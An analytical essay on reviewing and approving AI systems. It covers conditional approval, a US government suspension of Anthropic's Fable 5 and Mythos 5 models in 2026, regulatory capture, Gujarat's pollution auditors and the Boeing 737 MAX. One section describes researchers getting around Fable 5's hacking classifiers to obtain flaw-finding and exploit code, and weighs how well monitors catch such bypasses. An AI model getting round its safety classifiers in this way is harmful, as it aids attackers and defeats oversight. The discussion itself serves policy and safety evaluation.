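We can learn little from the experiment about whether the conditions were any good. The software checked only that the model had written something in the box for conditions. In a project called Falcon, Gemini found that the instructions for running a new system were still a draft. It approved the project on condition that someone approve the instructions before launch. The condition seems sensible, but it was still open when the review ended, and because the project was fictional, nobody can check whether anyone met it.

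Canale also warns that a condition can get lost between reviews. If one team approves a design on the condition that the developers add a private connection, and the next team sees only the word "approved", the project may go ahead without the connection. Canale suggests following one open condition through the whole process to check that its status changes only when somebody supplies the agreed evidence. A hospital could do this with the interpreter limit when it installs the triage tool at a second site.

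### When earlier use is worth the risk

Whether conditional approval does more good than harm depends largely on how quickly faulty systems are withdrawn. Suppose that 100 hospitals are each considering a different tool and that a full test takes six months. Eighty of the tools are sound, and each would prevent one serious harm a month. The other 20 are faulty, and each would cause two. If all the hospitals start using their tools immediately, the sound ones prevent 480 harms during the six months patients would otherwise have waited.

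If the hospitals switch off the faulty tools as soon as the test is over, those tools cause 240 harms, and starting early was better than waiting. If the conditions aren't met on time and the faulty tools stay in use for two years, they cause 960 harms, and waiting would have been better. Starting early and waiting break even if the faulty tools are in use for 12 months. If limits on use prevented three-quarters of the harm from the faulty tools without reducing the benefit, the break-even point would move to four years.

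This calculation is less precise for drugs, because the benefit of three extra years with a good drug and the harm of several years on a useless one vary enormously between diseases. The case for early approval is strongest for patients who would die before the confirmatory trial ended. By contrast, a hospital that already has experienced triage nurses can wait longer for evidence.

The example also leaves out how vendors respond. If they expect conditional approval for unfinished tools, they have less reason to finish them first. The committee could refuse to review a vendor's new products while the vendor is late in meeting a condition. When a vendor asks for more time, the committee should reduce what the tool may do. The first extension might confine the tool to one department, and the second to silent running, so that each delay reduces both the number of patients exposed and what the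 vendor can sell.

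## Refusing or withdrawing a system: the United States and frontier models in 2026

A condition on an approval works only if the reviewer is prepared to switch the system off. The US government did something close to that in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models three days after their release. It lifted the order 18 days later, once Anthropic had added a new safeguard.

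### Voluntary testing, and an order that disclaimed licensing

US reviews of frontier models began as a voluntary arrangement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers voluntarily let CAISI test new models before release.

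In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. The White House began to consider a formal review system.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president probably had no legal power to force developers to submit models for testing before release. The most likely source of that power, the Defense Production Act, lets the government gather information about industry, but it doesn't clearly cover compelling a company to hand over a model. They proposed that developers volunteer their models to CAISI two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious threat, the government's cybersecurity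 agency, CISA, could use an existing fund to help vulnerable organisations protect themselves. Developers would have a reason to agree, because none of them wants to be the company that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks.

The proposal needs no new law, and it would give defenders a head start even if nobody could make the model safer. But app developers took well over a year on average to install security patches, so three weeks would mainly help organisations that already patch quickly. Ball and Frazier didn't discuss export controls, the power the government used five weeks later.

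Even a voluntary scheme was controversial. In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned that morning, reportedly to pass on worries that voluntary review could become licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise one after the first serious scare, which came 17 days after publication.

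On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days (the draft had allowed 90) before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to select. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

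The order does not name CAISI. Later that month, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software.

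Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about it (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

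In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

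The fullest account from the government's side came from an unnamed official who spoke to Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. This reason differs from the bypass because Anthropic could repair a bypass but could do little about the security of government computers. It also better explains why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need to get around Fable 5's safeguards. A developer given both reasons can't tell what it has to do to get its model back.

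Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the order. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for any lawful purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Ball, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The government could have had both a grudge and a valid technical concern, so the evidence about the bypass matters more than the motive.

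On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, numbering more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a description too vague for another developer to use as a standard.

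### What the new classifier fixed

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look like hacking. The cutoff has to fall somewhere between a programmer fixing a bug and a criminal looking for a way in, and Anthropic deliberately set it so that the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A bypass that only gets these requests through should do little damage.

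Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places Amazon's bypass there. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. The eight included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

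Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway and reports that it blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique. To find out whether the new classifier stops a whole class of bypasses, a reviewer would have to test both the old and new classifiers on other, held-out bypasses aimed at the same kind of task. Without that comparison, nobody can rule out that the fix was partly cosmetic.

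Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Anthropic replies in part that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for people who keep trying.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards step in, a blocked user may get much the same help from the weaker model. On Anthropic's own account, then, the repair deprived attackers of very little. The best argument for the repair is that a bypass yielding something harmless now may show someone how to get something dangerous later.

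The repair makes ordinary coding and debugging harder for honest users because the new classifier flags more harmless requests, though Anthropic does not say how many more. If 1 coding request in 100,000 came from an attacker and the new classifier blocked an extra 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, it would block about 100 extra harmless requests for every request from an attacker. Some of those would come from programmers trying to make their own software safer, so a reviewer should measure the false alarms as carefully as the bypass.

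Anthropic adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". This would be more convincing if CAISI said so itself and gave the number of attempts and successes against each set of safeguards. If Anthropic's account is right and the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and issued the order, had to withdraw the model over one bypass. Perhaps its security officials knew of something worse that they could not disclose, but outsiders cannot check that.

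### No published standard

On 12 June the agencies were ten days into the 60 they had to design the framework. Transformer's editors, who think the government probably needs a power to stop dangerous models, called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

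The dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, and to judge that, the government needed a standard for bypasses. The classified benchmark would not have settled the matter even if it had been ready, because it measures how well a model can hack, and everyone already agreed that Mythos 5 could hack very well.

Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four criteria. The last column applies them to Amazon's technique, using what Anthropic has made public.

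| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | Low, if eight other models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different attacks it helps with | Low, if it is as narrow as Anthropic believes |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn it into an attack | Unclear |
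| Discoverability | How easily other people could find it | Possibly high, since Anthropic made it sound simple |

A shared scale would help, but the proposal does not yet specify how to combine low and high scores, or what total should lead a government to withdraw a model. The companies drafting it also have an interest in lenient rules. A government could adopt the four criteria and set the cut-off itself.

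The order's legal basis was as improvised as its technical one. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but people who use Fable 5 see only its answers, not its code or weights. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model by training on enough of its answers. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged it plausible. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

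Export law controls who may receive something. It gave Commerce no obvious way to order Anthropic to tighten a classifier within a week or to switch off only the model's help with security work. The government's enforcement pyramid therefore had a request at the bottom, a shutdown at the top and not much in between.

### What a private report might have achieved

In software security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and set a date for making it public. If Amazon and the government had done only this, Anthropic would probably have rated the bypass as minor and might not have fixed it. Anthropic had already declined to pause the release, and it still describes the exposed behaviour as routine defensive work. The stop therefore probably led Anthropic to make a repair that it would otherwise have made more slowly or not at all, though it is less clear whether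 the repair was worth having.

The stop may also have given the government some time to harden its systems, which a private report would not have done. It is harder to credit the stop with Anthropic's other promises to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to joint testing, and watch for reports of bypasses around the clock. Anthropic had already been working with officials on testing for nearly two years, and on the approach behind the executive order for about ten weeks.

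But Fable 5's users lost a product that many had just begun to rely on, and organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software had to stop for about two weeks. A group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos urged the government to reverse the order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. Governments abroad began to wonder whether they could depend on American AI. There was also the problem of displacement, since attackers who wanted this kind of help could turn to another model.

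The order may also make people less candid. Developers may share less with testers. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped to attack its safeguards, in an effort that took thousands of hours in total. Rasser worries that one technology company's unchecked claim about another set off the shutdown. If reporting a competitor's model can get it taken off the market within about a day, some companies will be tempted to exaggerate what they find.

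### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody can read

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

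This was much less disruptive than what happened to Fable 5, because the people affected had not yet started using the product. It was also a form of conditional approval, but neither side published what the government needed to see before it would lift the limit. Officials may have spent the 12 days running a demanding test or just waiting until they felt more comfortable, so other developers can't learn from this success how to get their own systems approved.

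The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would begin using the framework. Officials planned to discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that the disclosure was only partial. By early November the administration was refusing to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information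 on AI Testing Framework*.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists some of the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a future model like Fable might not be tested in Britain, which would remove an independent check on the American reviewers.

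It is sensible for the government to keep its hacking tests secret, both for the same reason the triage committee seals its held-out notes and to avoid teaching anyone to hack. But the committee tells the vendor in advance how many missed heart attacks it will accept. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends a similar split, in which the government may keep the tests classified but publishes the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review.

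### Voluntary, mandatory or at the president's discretion

Ball and Frazier hoped that voluntary testing would prevent a mandatory system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that the country got a mandatory one anyway. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, points out that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. A company can't easily refuse a request from an official who has just shut down a competitor.

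Two cases within a month show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law, though they are thin evidence of a lasting system. Developers have to allow for such delays when planning their next models. Conner grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The article proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would have helped in June even if the order was right, because they would have let Anthropic respond to the evidence.

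Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for going further and requiring review before release, because a voluntary system can't bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. Testers in many fields disagree about what counts as dangerous, but in cybersecurity a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, so the government could base a legal threshold on that. This argument is persuasive for deciding which models to review, but less so for deciding which to release, because of the dispute over safeguards. A law that banned every model able to hack as well as Mythos 5 would have banned Fable 5 with or without the new classifier.

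Another Just Security article, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, warns against trusting the executive with any such system. It notes that the 30 days in the executive order run until the developer shares the model with "trusted partners". The order does not define these partners or say when the public gets access, so the government and a few companies could keep a powerful model to themselves indefinitely. Large developers might welcome this, since it would protect them from smaller competitors, and the article expects that making the scheme mandatory would only entrench this arrangement.

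Both articles can be right, because the objection is more to secret criteria and unlimited discretion than to compulsion. Congress could require review and specify who decides, on what grounds and by when. Rasser proposes a permanent agency set up by law, with a range of emergency remedies and safeguards against capture. Until Congress acts, voluntary testing with published criteria is probably the best option, although it does nothing about a developer that refuses to take part.

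The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would deal only with emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, and make them build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The power to slow a model would supply one of the missing middle steps. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the bill as giving a power to act after catastrophic incidents. If that is the trigger, the power would not have covered Fable 5 and would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

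### When a hard stop is justified

Suppose somebody finds a fault in a system that people already use. Stopping the system is worth the cost if

q × s × H > C

Here q is the chance on a given day that somebody uses the fault to cause a disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, s is the share of that harm that the stop would prevent, and C is what users lose for each day without the system. With invented numbers, let q be 1 in 1,000, H $10 billion and C $5 million. If the stop would prevent all of the harm, it saves an expected $10 million a day, which is more than users lose, so it is worth it. If attackers could do 90% of the harm with other models, the stop saves an expected $1 million a day and is not worth it.

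Anthropic in effect claimed that s was close to zero when it compared the model with weaker ones. The government could not be sure of this on the first evening. If it had thought s was equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, a stop would have saved an expected $5.5 million a day, just enough to justify it until somebody had run the comparison. Running eight models on the same task should take days rather than weeks. Uncertainty can therefore justify a short stop for testing, but as the results come in, the government has to show that the danger is real or let the model return.

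The case for refusing to release a system is strongest when the harm would be severe and irreversible. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls, so it can add a classifier or switch the model off when someone finds a new bypass. A developer can't take back model weights that people have downloaded. Reviewers can effectively stop a downloadable model with dangerous abilities only before its release, so they should demand more evidence then. They should also demand more evidence before the release of a hosted model if a single successful misuse could kill thousands of people.

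A government also needs a criterion that the developer could have known beforehand. For a bypass, the criterion might be that the technique lets an ordinary user carry out a serious attack, that no widely available model offers the same ability, and that an independent tester has reproduced it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have failed the second condition. If the technique had met a public criterion, the order would have been harder to dismiss as a grudge.

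Finally, the order should give the developer a way to get the model back into use. It should name the fault, the test the repaired model must pass and the date by which the reviewer will run that test, and it should lapse unless the government renews it with reasons. Anthropic got its models back after two weeks of working closely with the government on the evidence and the repair. That was supportive remediation with the system switched off, but the triage vendor would know from the first day which patients its tool had failed and how many errors the committee would accept next time.

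## Keeping advice and judgment apart: capture and lowered standards

Suppose the hospital's committee has spent six months helping the triage vendor. It suggested the cause of the interpreter fault, recommended more third-person notes and watched two versions fail. Refusing the next version would mean admitting that the committee's own advice was bad, so the committee now has a reason to want the tool to pass, even though nobody has offered a bribe. Capture, a reviewer's drift towards serving the applicants it oversees instead of the public, can begin this way.

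Reviewers can also be captured because they depend on the applicant. The vendor holds the training data and the logs, and may share less with a committee that has just refused its product. A private testing firm needs fees and wants the vendor to hire it again. The committee's only data scientist may hope to work for the vendor. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why the prospect of a job can be harder to police than a bribe. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. A future job can be left unspoken, because both sides can see what happened to earlier officials who were helpful.

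Small exceptions can also lower standards. The committee accepts a tool that misses at most 2% of heart attacks. A good vendor's tool misses 2.2%, and the committee approves it because the difference is tiny. The next vendor points out that a tool with a 2.2% miss rate is already in use and asks for a slightly higher limit. If each exception raises the limit by a tenth, it reaches 4.3% after eight exceptions, more than double the original, without the committee ever voting to double it.

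### Capture or a better rule

Sometimes the rule was wrong. Suppose the vendor argues that a limit of 1 in 50 is too strict because experienced nurses miss 1 in 30. If the committee gives its nurses the same notes and confirms this, the limit is keeping out tools that would save lives, and the committee should relax it.

A justified change to a limit has the same outcome as capture, so the difference has to be in how the committee reached its decision. The committee should have evidence from sources besides the applicant. It should change the limit for every vendor, ideally before it knows whether this one would benefit. It can also ask whether it would have accepted the same argument from a company it had never met.

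A committee that learns only from vendors can lower its standards even if it acts honestly. Vendors complain about rules that are too strict but have little reason to mention those that are too lax, so a committee that corrects every error it hears about will relax the strict rules without tightening the lax ones. To avoid this, it has to look for rules that are too lax itself, for instance by asking interpreters which patients waited too long.

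### Nursing-home inspectors

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms of capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems homes had meeting the standards, and some were not tough. Former senior managers from the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Inspectors who hoped for an industry job were more likely to show the other two forms.

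However, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers did much to explain how strictly they enforced the rules. An inspector can apparently feel sorry for a manager and still write up the violation. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994), another study of Australian nursing homes, found that homes improved more where inspectors trusted the industry. Inspectors may have trusted the homes that were going to improve anyway, but the result is still a reason not to treat every friendly relationship as capture.

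Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so it could become softer even if no individual inspector did. Suppose an agency has 20 tough inspectors and 20 soft ones. Each year, 20% of the tough ones and 10% of the soft ones leave, and half of the recruits are tough. In the long run, only a third of its inspectors will be tough. An organization that reviews AI systems should therefore ask departing staff why they are leaving, and check whether staff who refuse systems are promoted as often as those who approve them.

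Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's character or career, and they opposed restrictions on hiring from or into the industry. Later evidence on this "revolving door" is mixed. Zheng's *The revolving door* (2015) reports that a growing number of studies find either no clear capture effect or more aggressive regulation. One explanation is that regulators show their expertise to future employers by being tough. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) criticizes the debate for still treating all such moves as a single practice. For AI, a blanket ban would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they work for the companies that build them. A narrower rule would keep reviewers out of decisions about any company they recently worked for or are discussing a job with.

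A cooperative policy can also be a cover for doing less. Rechtschaffen (2000) reports in *Competing Visions* that many US states moved from penalties towards advice in the 1990s and also inspected less. According to very rough federal figures, state hazardous-waste inspections fell by 50% between 1996 and 1998. Federal auditors reviewed air-pollution inspections in four states and judged about 18% too superficial to establish whether the plant was complying. Tight budgets may explain part of this, but a hospital that announces a coaching programme should be able to show that it runs at least as many tests as before.

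### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep a reviewer honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have needed an annual environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution, recommends improvements and reports to the state regulator. The auditor therefore advises the plant while also giving the regulator evidence that could be used against it.

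An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, some auditors presumably never took proper measurements, because plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

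- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

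The plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The experiment is more useful than most of the field studies of advice and enforcement, which measured only compliance.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep getting work despite the rechecks. If nobody rechecks the readings, the plant can secretly pay the auditor extra. The old system's three-year limit was evidently not enough on its own.

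Some of this should carry over to AI. A second tester can run exactly the same version of the triage tool on the same notes, which is easier than measuring smoke ten days later. A judgment such as "the safeguards are adequate" is harder to recheck, because two honest testers may disagree. The rechecks also need a regulator that acts on the results, since otherwise even an accurate report gives a plant no reason to clean up.

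### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", who judged its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

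The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's representatives knew things about MCAS that could have changed the FAA's decision. A Boeing test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, where federal guidelines assume four, and found the result "catastrophic". Four representatives knew about this test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. In 2016 another representative worried about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues decided that repeated activation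 broke no requirement, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. According to minutes from a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the House committee that the team had only decided to keep the name MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing made the software more powerful at low speeds and within hours asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to remove it did not know about the change, although another FAA office did.

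In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing too, as when they overruled their own experts about lightning protection on the 787. The agency also granted the MAX an exception to a requirement for a modern crew-alert system, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. Such systems had been common on newly designed airliners since 1982, but the MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft certified in 1967. The alerts might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

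The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they blame "regulatory capture". The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was more restrained, concluding in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. Both accounts can be right, because a captured agency can follow all its procedures. Overwork and poor communication probably explain a good deal too. With so few engineers, the FAA office would have missed things even if all of them had distrusted Boeing.

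When the FAA retested how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

### How the safeguards work

Certifiers have long had rules against selling advice to the companies they judge. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for firms that certify management systems, forbids those firms from advising clients on the systems. Anyone who has advised a client normally can't take part in its certification for at least two years. Auditors can explain which requirement a company failed, but they may not suggest the cause or the solution. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for firms that certify products, also bars certifiers from consulting for their clients. Someone who did not carry out the evaluation must make the certification decision.

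Article 31 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has similar rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems. These bodies must be independent of the developer and may not do consultancy that could compromise their judgment. A developer can get help in a regulatory sandbox instead, so the Act gives coaching and judging to different organisations.

These rules stop a certifier from approving its own work, or from finding faults so that it can sell the repair. But they usually let the applicant choose and pay the certifier, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

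Separate teams inside one organisation can provide some of the same protection. Two members of the triage committee could coach the vendor while three others who have never met the vendor make the decision. The coaches' boss should not be able to overrule the judges. Some evidence for this comes from finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit-rating agency in which an internal surveillance team made more accurate judgments than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings.

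Random assignment prevents vendors from shopping for a lenient reviewer and reviewers from winning more work by being lenient. One hospital may have too few reviewers for this, but ten hospitals could share a list and draw a name for each tool. Vendors would pay a fixed fee into a common fund.

In a blind recheck, a second reviewer tests the same version without knowing the first verdict. Even occasional rechecks make systematic leniency risky. If each approval has a 20% chance of a recheck, a reviewer who approves 15 bad tools has a 96% chance that a colleague will recheck at least one. The hospital should recheck some refusals too, or its reviewers will learn that refusing is the only safe choice.

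Rotation limits how close a reviewer and a vendor can get, but each new reviewer has to learn how the product works. In Earnhart and Glicksman's survey of chemical plants, those with good relationships with regulators, which included dealing with the same official, tended to do more self-audits. A sensible compromise is for each vendor to keep the same coach while the judges rotate.

If the committee publishes its reasons, other vendors and patients can see when it treats similar tools differently. It should publish the limit, the result and any exception, and state whether the exception applies to later applicants. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for frontier models while the US government keeps its testing framework secret.

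A seat for affected third parties brings in people who gain nothing from an approval. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have all the regulator's information, a place in its negotiations and the power to take a firm to court themselves. For the triage tool, the seat could go to an association of medical interpreters, who might know that a neighbour or a child often translates at night. But such a group may lack technical knowledge or oppose any tool that makes mistakes, and the vendor could capture it with a donation. The hospital could pay for a technical adviser to the group and let the group demand a recheck and publish a dissent, but not veto an approval. Ayres and Braithwaite would have groups compete for the seat, so that a group that became too friendly with the firm could lose it.

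### What the judge loses

Separation has a drawback, because the coach learns things that the judge needs. The 737 MAX is also an example of this. Engineers who checked designs for the FAA used to deal regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a newer system, Boeing's managers stood between the engineers in this role and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions those experts received. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that an international review found this arrangement prevented people from raising concerns freely.

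The triage committee could lose information in the same way. Suppose the coach notices that the tool misses 1 in 4 heart attacks when a neighbour translates, but doesn't tell the judges. Only 5 of the judges' 240 sealed notes involve a neighbour translating, and the tool gets all the others right. The judges allow one error, so the tool has a 63% chance of passing. If the coach had told them, they could have collected 40 such notes, and the tool would almost certainly have failed.

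The coach should therefore give the judges a written record of every version tried, every fault found and every weakness it still suspects, but not its opinion on whether the tool should pass. The judges should tell the coach nothing about the sealed notes. The record won't include everything, since a vendor that knows the coach will report its weaknesses may hide some of them. The committee still has to explain the arrangement at the first meeting, because a vendor that discovers it later will probably stop talking altogether.

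### Pass-fail reviews can drift too

Reviewers can come to serve applicants even if they give no advice, so a hospital may not avoid these problems by refusing to help vendors. If the vendors' trade association persuades the hospital to measure only overall accuracy, an incorruptible committee can apply that rule strictly and still approve every tool with the interpreter fault. Gujarat's auditors also worked with a simple limit, and many just wrote down a number below it.

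Political pressure from above can weaken a strict review. McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, reported that an investigation by Senator Charles Grassley's staff found American inspectors who felt pressure from their bosses to downgrade problems, describe them more positively or leave them out. The article does not give the number of inspectors, so it is evidence that this happened but not of how often. Grassley suggested letting inspectors report such pressure anonymously, which would also suit an AI reviewer.

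Reviewers may lower their standards because they are overloaded, even if no one persuades them to. When FAA staff checked companies with delegated powers, they often reported paperwork errors instead of faults that could bring down an aircraft, according to an earlier audit that the House committee cites. If the number of AI tools submitted to the hospital triples while its staff stays the same, the hospital's committee may start reading the vendors' summaries and stop running its own tests. It would do better to let a queue form, or to review the most dangerous tools first and keep the others out of use until it reaches them.

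### Figures to track

A reviewer can watch a few figures for early signs of trouble. None of them proves anything, because each has an innocent explanation too.

| Figure | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More exceptions per 100 decisions | Exceptions are becoming the standard | The rule does not suit a new kind of tool |
| More attempts per approval | Vendors pass by trying repeatedly | The committee is coaching harder cases |
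| More overdue conditions | Nobody enforces the deadlines | Hospitals are slow to supply test notes |
| More incidents with one reviewer's approvals | That reviewer is too lenient | That reviewer handles the riskiest tools |
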